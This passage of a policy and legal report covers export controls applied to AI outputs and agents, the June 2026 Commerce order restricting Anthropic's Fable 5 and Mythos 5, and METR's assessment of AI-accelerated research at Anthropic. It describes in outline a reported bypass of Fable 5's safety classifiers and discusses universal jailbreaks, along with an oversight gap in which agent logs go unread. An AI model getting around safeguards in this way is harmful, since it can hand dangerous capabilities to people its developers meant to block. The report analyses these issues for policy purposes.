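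The government can impose civil penalties on an exporter who broke the rules without knowing it (strict liability), but a criminal conviction requires proof that the exporter acted willfully. An exporter facing a civil penalty therefore cannot defend herself by saying she did not know what her AI agent had done, though a researcher accused of misconduct can.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

The Law Reform Institute, a policy group, tested whether public AI models already produce controlled information and described the test in *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published in Just Security. The institute worked with an expert who had previously analyzed for the State Department whether items fell under the ITAR. They questioned models from four leading US developers about several categories of defense items, and the expert's experience helped them assess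 whether the answers would probably count as technical data. Every model produced such data in at least one category. The institute has not disclosed the categories, to avoid helping people get around the rules.

The testers asked plain questions and did not use jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, so a determined user would probably have got more. But the institute set out only to show that models can do this, not to measure how often they do. Nobody built anything from the answers to check whether they were right, and the State Department did not rule on them.

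Accuracy matters for the law as well as for security, because technical data is information "required" to make or use a defense item. A company could argue that a plausible but wrong design is not technical data, since nobody needs it to make or use the item. That argument is weaker for an answer with nine correct steps and one mistake, because the correct steps might qualify by themselves. It also gets weaker as models improve, and developers have released more capable models since the test.

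### Why the author doesn't matter

The institute argues that both sets of regulations clearly cover what AI models write. Neither set's definition of controlled information mentions who produced it. A missile schematic is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI model produced it.

It is hard to dispute that export controls cover technical data written by an AI. In Thaler's copyright case, the judges found references to human authors throughout the Copyright Act, including to their lifespans and widows. The export-control definitions of technology and technical data contain no similar references. Export controls also exist to keep information from certain recipients, not to reward whoever produced it.

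The rules are hard to apply to chatbots. Their drafters had in mind one party sending an identifiable item to another, as Tech Policy Press points out, but anyone can use a chatbot from anywhere at any time.

### Who is the exporter?

The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control" the sending of the item, such as Boeing when it ships a part to a foreign buyer. If a chatbot gives controlled technology to a user in another country, the user is the recipient, and the chatbot can't be the exporter because it is not a person. That leaves the company that runs the chatbot. The institute thinks this company fits the definition because it decides who may use the model and what safeguards the model has. Because liability is strict, the company could be responsible even if the user tricked the model into answering.

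AI companies could reply by citing an opinion about cloud computing. In 2008 a company asked BIS whether a firm that rents out computing power becomes the exporter of whatever its customers produce with it. BIS (2009) said no, because the exporter acts for whoever gets the main benefit of the export, which in this case was the foreign customer. But exporters have to be in the United States, so the customer could not be the exporter either. Taken literally, the opinion means that such an export has no exporter.

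In 2011 BIS decided that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export when its foreign technicians see customers' controlled technology. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) concluded that this left the customer as the only possible exporter, although customers rarely know who maintains the servers. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they meet the definition of "exporter".

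The cloud opinions are a poor defense for an AI company. The 2009 opinion concerned providers that could not see what their customers were running, and the results came from the customers' own data, whereas a chatbot gives the user information she did not have. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) also says that using software on an American server involves no export of software but that "there may be export of technology". The 2009 reasoning fits better if a customer uploads her own drawings and the model only converts them to another format.

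If one of Alder's AI agents emails a controlled chip design to a contractor abroad, Alder is the exporter, just as it would be if an engineer had sent it. The government would not have to prove that Alder knew about the email, at least to impose a civil penalty, whereas Alder would have to prove what Birch knew to win a trade-secret case over stolen files.

### One answer, three users

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get the product in BIS's illustration past 400 megahertz, and the chatbot explains techniques D and E. The institute uses an example with three users to show how much depends on who is asking, and the table applies that example to this answer.

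| User | What the answer is in law | What the company sees |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian citizen in Canada | An export to Canada, which may need no license | A Canadian internet address |
| South African citizen in the US | A deemed export to South Africa, which may need a license | An American address, like most of its customers' |
| Russian citizen in Russia | An export to Russia, which the law may prohibit entirely | A Russian address, or another country's if the user disguises it |

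Blocking Russian addresses would stop only Russians who don't hide their location. Location data would not identify the South African, and if she has a green card, giving her the answer is not an export. If the product were a defense item, the company would need authorization for all three users unless a narrow exemption covered the Canadian.

In 2009 BIS told a cloud company that it did not have to ask customers their nationality, because renting out computing power was not an export. That guidance does not help a company whose AI gives answers that are exports. Such a company could require a passport from every user, but it would lose many of them, and a passport would not always settle a user's nationality. When someone's most recent citizenship or residency is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties. Graylin and Rosenwasser recount that when the Commerce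 Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, the company withdrew them for everyone because it could not sort users by national origin in real time.

The company would also have to recognize that the answer contains controlled technology, which normally takes an expert hours. For *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the think tank IAPS tested Claude Opus 4.8 on a related task, assigning items to the right entry on the Commerce Department's control list. The results were promising, and the model identified an Nvidia AI board from a picture alone. But it sometimes picked up hints from descriptions that used the same thresholds as the list, and IAPS asked only a few questions. IAPS also notes that no errors are acceptable, and that checking a classification takes a person as much effort as making it.

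Even a very good automatic filter would fall far short of that standard. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, of which 1,000 contain controlled technology, and the filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly. Each day it would let through 10 controlled answers, each a possible violation, and block about a million harmless ones.

### Published information

The EAR and the ITAR both exempt information that is already public, because controlling it would be futile and would restrict research and debate. A chatbot that repeats a textbook is therefore not exporting controlled information.

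Under the EAR, technology is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. The ITAR has a fixed list of channels, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that includes bookstores, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States but does not mention websites. Other public releases need government approval first. A model trained on the open internet may therefore repeat information that is exempt under the EAR but still controlled under the ITAR.

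Models also combine sources. Suppose one public paper describes technique D and another describes E, but nobody has written that using them together gets the product past 400 megahertz. The institute argues that a model's answer saying so can be new controlled information, even if both techniques are public. The answer is not a publication, because the company gives it to one person.

The opposing argument, that the user could have read both papers and worked it out, is persuasive when the model only collects or paraphrases what its sources state, or when any competent engineer would see the connection. It is much less persuasive when the connection is the difficult part. A human consultant who worked out a controlled design from public papers and emailed it to a client in Russia could not defend himself by pointing out that the papers were public, and there is no reason to treat a chatbot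 company better.

Unlike the consultant, a model often cannot show where its ideas came from, a problem that also came up in the dispute over Miller's sphere-packing argument. To rely on the exemption, the company would have to search the literature for each doubtful answer. It could instead post the answer on a public website. For most technology, the EAR would then no longer apply, even though the Russian could still read the answer.

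### Research that somebody means to publish

The EAR also exempts technology that comes from "fundamental research" and is "intended to be published", because researchers need to share results with colleagues before publishing them. BIS defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people in the field normally publish and share widely, provided that the researchers have not accepted any restriction meant to protect commercial secrets or national security. The researchers must be free to publish. A sponsor may review a paper first only for limited purposes, such as removing the sponsor's confidential information or briefly delaying publication to protect a patent.

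The ITAR exemption is narrower. According to Louisiana Tech University's guidance for its staff, it covers only research at accredited American universities, so an AI company cannot use it for work in its own laboratories. International export-control rules also generally exempt basic scientific research and public information, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

All this wording assumes researchers who have intentions about their results. An AI agent doesn't intend to publish anything in a sense the law recognizes, and it can't accept or refuse a restriction. A BIS note to the rule resolves most of this problem by saying that results become subject to the EAR once "a researcher, institution or company" decides to keep them proprietary. The company's intentions can therefore stand in for the agent's.

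The exemption therefore almost never applies to Alder. Its engineers have signed confidentiality agreements, so they are not free to publish, and its results ordinarily stay secret. Alder also cannot claim both trade secret protection and the exemption for the same results, because the precautions it takes to keep them secret are evidence that it does not intend to publish them.

OpenAI's mathematics is a harder case. The company planned to publish at least some of its model's results, but it could not know in advance what they would be. If one had turned out to help people break a widely used encryption method, a foreign employee who read it before the company decided to withhold it could have argued that it was exempt as fundamental research. After that decision, the company might have needed a license to show the result to another foreign employee, if it counted as controlled technology.

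### Foreign staff and internal models

Export controls do not cover all secret research. Alder's training schedule, for example, is probably not controlled technology, because it is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of any listed product. But advanced AI chips are listed, so if Alder's agents design one and an engineer who is an Indian citizen reads their report in California, Alder has made a deemed export to India and may need a license.

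Alder has released nothing until she opens it. The agents can pass the design around freely inside the United States, because a "foreign person" must be a human being or an organization. But sending the design unencrypted to a server abroad is an export even if only a machine reads it.

The institute warns that AI companies run a particular risk with unreleased models, which can be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safeguards. Foreign nationals make up a substantial share of the people who work on AI in the United States, and one of them could ask an internal model an innocent question and receive controlled technology in reply.

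This problem is easier to manage than the one with public chatbots, because an employer can find out its staff's citizenship. The institute recommends technology control plans, which universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use. At an AI company, such a plan would log staff's prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, and would include personnel screening, access limits, training and regular audits. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains that employing a foreign researcher is not itself a violation, and that the issue is which information she receives. Alder could therefore restrict its chip project to people with the right authorization without excluding foreign engineers from its other work.

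Logs only help if somebody reads them, and Alder's agents write far more than its staff can read. Restricting whole projects would be more practical than trying to classify every answer. But it would still miss an agent that strays into a controlled subject while working on an unrestricted project, which is more likely the more freedom agents have to choose their own experiments.

Access rules can also hinder safety work. AI companies test whether their models could help someone build biological weapons, and many of the best experts are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how writing test questions, sharing results and fixing weaknesses can each count as an export. Companies want to finish these tests in weeks, but a license can take a month or more. Companies without one can delay the product, exclude the foreign experts or risk a violation. In October 2025, OpenAI complained to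 the White House about "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorization.

Companies can avoid some of this burden under present law. They need no license to share certain biological information under the EAR with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. BIS and the State Department can also issue authorizations that last several years. Bloomfield and colleagues would go further and create a safe harbor for approved organizations, which would have to screen staff, keep records for the government and accept audits. That seems a good trade, since the government would learn more about these tests than it does now.

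They also note that export controls give companies a reason to test their models, because a company may be liable for what its public model tells foreign users. Strict liability encourages testing more than the misconduct rules do, since under those rules a researcher who measures her agent's error rate creates evidence against herself. An AI company that avoids testing gains no protection from civil penalties, though it could still face criminal charges if it found a problem and ignored it.

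### Enforcement and foreign models

The institute does not think the government should require every controlled answer to be blocked, because users can lie about who they are and safeguards fail. It wants BIS and the State Department to issue guidance, focus on the most dangerous technologies and be more flexible about the rest.

Some change along these lines seems unavoidable. Under a literal reading, a company could violate the rules every day despite taking every reasonable precaution, and officials would choose whom to punish. Whatever officials decide, they would depend on companies to keep logs and share them, because they would have little other evidence. SIPRI notes that transfers of software and information are much less visible to authorities than shipments of goods, and that some companies and researchers may not realize they are exporters.

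The main objection to strict enforcement is foreign competition. If an American chatbot refuses to explain techniques D and E, the Russian can ask a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot, two Chinese companies that do not face comparable restrictions. If its answer is just as good, the American company loses a customer and Russia still gets the information. The EAR lets BIS relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but BIS decides this one item at a time. That procedure does not suit a model that can answer questions about thousands of items.

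The objection depends on whether foreign models' answers are as good, and the institute tested only American models. The institute or the government could put the same questions to the leading Chinese models and have the same kind of expert judge the answers. There would be little reason to punish American companies for answers that the Chinese models matched, but where the American answers were better, controls could still keep them from Russia until the Chinese models caught up.

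## Export controls: the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The Law Reform Institute was concerned that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and put two whole models under export control. For 18 days, Anthropic needed a license to let any foreign national, including its own employees, use them.

### From the executive order to the end of the controls

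On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, highlights a clause stating that nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

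A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got around those safeguards.

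On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any "foreign person" access, anywhere in the world. The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

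Lutnick relaxed the order two weeks later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter of June 26, which let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 without a license. The exemption included the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

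### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave a fuller account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He thought the bypass could produce a working cyber weapon.

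Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As it understood the technique, someone had asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which turned up a few minor ones that were already known. It argued that no developer can yet make a model that resists every such technique, so a general standard of recalling models over one narrow technique would stop all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

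Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the government has published no evidence of its own. If the results are right, the order could not have kept these particular abilities from China.

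They don't address the government's broader concern, though. A small hole in a safeguard suggests there may be larger ones, and Anthropic had itself predicted that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The model behind Fable 5's safeguards could, by the company's own account, find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

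The dispute ended with safety concessions from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for joint research.

### A private letter in place of a public rule

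Officials call a notice like Lutnick's an "is informed" letter. BIS uses it to tell one company privately that, effective immediately, the company needs a license for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about chip sales to China, usually naming particular customers. No earlier letter is known to have covered every foreigner in the world.

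These letters also get less scrutiny than license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in July that nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the letter to Anthropic (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on a risk evaluation by a different part of the department.

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence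 in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

Section 744.22 fits the danger Lutnick described but not the scope of his order, which also covered people who don't work for Chinese military intelligence, such as ordinary programmers in Canada. Unlike Section 744.22, Section 4817 isn't limited to particular countries, but it covers only "technologies", so Lutnick had to assume that a model is one.

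### Is a model a "technology"?

Earlier AI controls dealt mostly with chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration added model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the control list. Weights are an easy case for export controls because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it did not enforce it.

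Lutnick's order named the models themselves. But the EAR define technology in relation to some other item, just as techniques D and E related to a listed product. Mayer Brown notes that the letter identified no item for which the models were required.

Rozenshtein suggests that because the EAR cover some equipment and software for carrying out cyberattacks, a model's answer that helps someone develop or use them might be controlled technology. The Law Reform Institute makes a similar argument about weapons. This reasoning could justify controlling particular answers, but Lutnick's order also stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 to draft a letter or fix a spreadsheet. Anthropic's filters were supposed to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, so a ban on all use makes sense only if the filters did not work. The two sides disagreed about whether they did.

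### Is using a model an export?

Even if a model is a controlled item, a customer who uses it over the internet may not receive it. The BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 on cloud computing support this view, and BIS still had them on its website in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS power over remote use, but the bill had not become law when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power. That inference is reasonable, although Congress sometimes passes a bill only to confirm what an agency can already do.

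Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* looks at the wording of the regulations, under which a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item may not count as a release, and that merely potential access does not. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

The department's best reply is probably that a rival can distill a model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can work back from an ordinary compiled program to something like its source code, yet the EAR do not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Distillation also produces a different model with some of the same abilities, not a copy of the original.

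The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software. This is hard to combine with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not published it either.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a court to decide these questions. The company makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5, and employs developers in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the order set aside, according to The Next Web (2026). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no category on the control list covers access to models in the cloud.

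No judge ruled on the argument. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Legion's lawyers say in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat. Anthropic, which had more at stake than any customer, negotiated instead of suing. The government gave up the order without a court rejecting any of the legal arguments behind it. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path in the executive order.

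### Colleagues divided by passport

The order particularly affected Anthropic's own research, because the company's models do a growing share of it. If the order had lasted, Anthropic would have had to decide by nationality which of its researchers could work with those models.

Suppose Alder uses a model covered by the same kind of order, and one of its engineers in California is an Indian citizen on a work visa. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign employees can also use a model indirectly, through internal tools or agents. The table shows what the order might cover, and what would change if the government controlled only dangerous answers.

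| What the engineer does | Control on the whole model, as in June | Control on dangerous answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the agent a task | Alder needs a license | Only if the reply contains controlled technology |
| Posts in a team channel where the agent reads and replies | Probably needs a license, as indirect use | Only if a reply contains controlled technology |
| Reads a report the agent wrote for an American colleague | Unclear, since she sees the output but did not use the model | Only if the report contains controlled technology |
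| Supplies data that the agent analyzes for others | Probably no license, since she receives nothing | No license |

The unclear case in the third row matters most for automated research. At AL4, people mainly supervise, and they do it by reading what agents have written. An engineer who isn't allowed to read the reports can't supervise, although she could still do the work the agents depend on.

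Whether the order applied to someone depended on their immigration status as well as their citizenship. A rumor spread in June that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher at Anthropic, could not use the company's models. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that he has a green card, so the order did not apply to him. Two researchers with the same citizenship and job could therefore have had different access.

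Rozenshtein warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's exemption of June 26 for Anthropic's staff partly addressed this, but Fable 5, the model whose safeguards needed fixing, remained under export control for four more days. A longer control could do much more harm. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies and return to China. An order that lasted 18 days is unlikely to have had much of this effect, but a permanent one might.

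An agent has no nationality and is not a "foreign person", so if Alder runs a Chinese model on its own servers in California, that model may read a controlled chip design that the Indian engineer may not. Deemed-export rules exist because people travel, change jobs and have ties to other countries, none of which applies to a model on Alder's servers. But a model with an internet connection can send a file abroad in a second, so for agents the equivalent of a nationality check is a limit on which networks they can reach.

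### Help from a "US person"

Export law also restricts help, as well as items. Under section 744.6 of the EAR, a "US person" needs a license to support the development, production or use of missiles or of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. "Support" includes any service that may assist the project. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, this applies even if everything involved is foreign or public. In 2022 BIS extended the rule to cover help with making advanced chips in China. The ITAR similarly require Americans to get authorization before helping a foreign person with a listed weapon.

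The definition of a US person covers citizens, green-card holders, companies organized under American law, and any person in the United States. The Indian engineer at Alder is therefore a US person when she gives help, even though she is a foreign person when she receives controlled technology.

An agent is not a person of any kind, so the law does not treat its help as the agent's own. If someone at Alder directs the agent, the help is still covered, because the employee and the company are both US persons and the agent is their tool. The law is less clear when a customer abroad gives the instructions. Suppose the customer has Alder's agent spend three days improving the guidance software for what he calls a weather rocket but is really a missile. Alder has supplied a service that assisted the project, but under section 744.6 it is liable only if it knew about the missile or BIS had warned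 it.

Under these rules, a company can "know" something if it was aware of a high probability that it was true, or if it deliberately avoided finding out. A human consultant who spent three days on the software would probably have realized what it was for. The agent may have had the same evidence and even logged its suspicions, but no employee read the logs. It is an open question whether a warning in an unread log counts as the company's knowledge. If it does not, a company could protect itself by reading fewer logs, as long as it was not deliberately avoiding them.

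The US-person rule still suits AI services better than the June order did. BIS would not have to decide that a model is a technology or that using it is an export. It could notify a company that serving certain foreign military users counts as support for them, without restricting the Canadian programmers. In December 2022 Congress widened the power behind such notices to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services in general. According to CSET, this power could be useful where officials cannot define in advance which AI systems are dangerous. But the rule covers only American companies and people, so it could not stop DeepSeek from providing the same help.

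### China's draft list and the American chip rule

On October 16, 2026, China published its own draft list, which would add 40 technologies to its export controls, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the list would ban the export of 14 and restrict 26. The bans would cover the core technology of models trained on the state's key sensitive data, and of agents that serve national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

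The draft takes the opposite position to Lutnick's on remote use. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Alibaba could therefore sell answers from such a model to a company in Brazil, but would need permission to install the model on that company's servers. This rule is much easier to follow because nobody has to check users' nationality, but it doesn't stop foreign users from getting dangerous answers from the model. Beijing may go further, because officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

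The Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This resembles the American exemption for published information, and it is simpler to apply to AI-written research than the exemption for work that someone intends to publish, because it depends on whether the work is public and not on what a researcher or an agent intended. It also benefits companies that release their methods, as many Chinese developers already do. The consultation closed on November 15, and until the final list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

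Chinese developers had been renting advanced Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which let them train models without importing hardware. An American rule of November 19, 2026 now requires a license for advanced AI chips if they are for data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

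The license covers the chips, which have been on the control list for years, so BIS doesn't have to claim that renting out a computer is an export. Controlling the chips still makes remote use harder, because remote use depends on them. The same method would not work for Fable 5, because its weights are on American servers and Anthropic can serve foreign users without shipping anything abroad.

### Whether export law is the right tool

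There is a good argument for controlling who may use a powerful model. A foreign intelligence service doesn't need the weights of Mythos 5 if it can put questions to the model, so a control on weights alone would miss much of the danger. Access can also be revoked. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, whereas nobody can recall a blueprint after the wrong person has read it. The government also had few other options. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order is best understood as an attempt to deal with a safety problem, and that it applied to foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available.

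The order was a poor match for that problem. The reported danger was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and an American criminal could use it as easily as a Russian spy. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off foreigners and leaving the flawed model available to everyone in the United States who qualified. The order dealt with the flaw for all users only because Anthropic could not limit the cutoff to foreigners.

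Keeping the models from Chinese and Russian military intelligence would have been a more sensible aim for the order, but a ban on every foreigner was far too broad for that. It would also have been fairly easy to evade, since a spy agency can use an American front company. The order cut off people who defend computer systems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift it, and the think tank CEPA concludes that the shutdown hurt defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground.

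Anthropic's critics had a fair point too. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus remarked that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay asking for government power to block models that outside assessors judge unacceptably risky. He had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions. The letter, which was private and named no standard, gave no such protection.

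Mayer Brown suggests a more modest improvement within export law. Once officials know which technical features worry them, BIS could publish a temporary control on any model that has them. Developers would know the threshold before they released a model, and OpenAI and Anthropic would face the same one. But the control would still depend on the user's nationality, so it would not address domestic jailbreaks. A rule that addressed them would have to depend on what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, whoever is using it. Rozenshtein argues that Congress would have to pass such a licensing law, with meaningful standards and a defined process.

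The administration has chosen a less formal arrangement. The same day Lutnick relaxed the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. In early August officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the executive order had called for, but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

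## Oversight of AI companies whose research is done by AI: METR's assessment of Anthropic

The government never published its evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous, so the public had to rely on Anthropic's own tests. Outsiders know even less about an AI company's internal research, because much of it concerns unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI systems, study its research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5 and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence from the version that readers saw.

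### What METR could look at

METR's assessment lasted eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and took the equivalent of two and a half METR employees working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze the data.

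METR called this access unprecedented, but it had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to test for itself (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, and it could not insist on an answer because its access depended on Anthropic's permission.

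### How METR arrived at "twice as fast"

METR measured progress with an index called AECI. This is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had risen in two periods:

speed-up = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

The answer was about 1.9. If the models had been gaining 10 points a year, they would now be gaining about 19.

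The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Other reasonable assumptions gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the first is right, the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. The public evidence is not enough to tell which is right.

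Including unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once with Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to believe. METR dated each internal model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it.

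Most of the METR team settled on a figure of about two, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. They limited the claim to "well-specified tasks", meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable result. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the best models have little room left to improve on them.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, an 80% share means that AI adds about 0.8 times the old pace, and that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without it.

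The 80% is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also reported that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on their own, although researchers saw early signs of this.

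In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff also estimated how much faster the best internal model made their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

Cotra starts from the fact that models improve through more computing and better methods. If each used to supply half of the progress and computing keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Better methods need both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments has not sped up, the improvement in methods rises only with the square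 root of labor, so improving them two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. She raises this to roughly ten because the easy ideas run out sooner, and compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

The match between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because if labor mattered twice as much as computing, tripling the improvement in methods would take only about five times the labor. Emoji votes are also weak evidence, as METR itself said. But the direction of the argument is sound and matters for oversight. For progress to double, people's work must speed up by much more than a factor of two, so each employee has to take responsibility for many more experiments.

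### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted parts. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the redactions, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

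Anthropic said the missing details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, agreed on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

The invented company Alder shows why this reason deserves to be taken seriously. Suppose METR assessed Alder and found that its progress had sped up because agents had discovered the training schedule that saves $100 million. The most convincing evidence would be a description of the schedule, which a rival would pay for. Even a one-sentence hint, like the one an engineer might carry to Birch, would let a rival's agents find the schedule much more cheaply.

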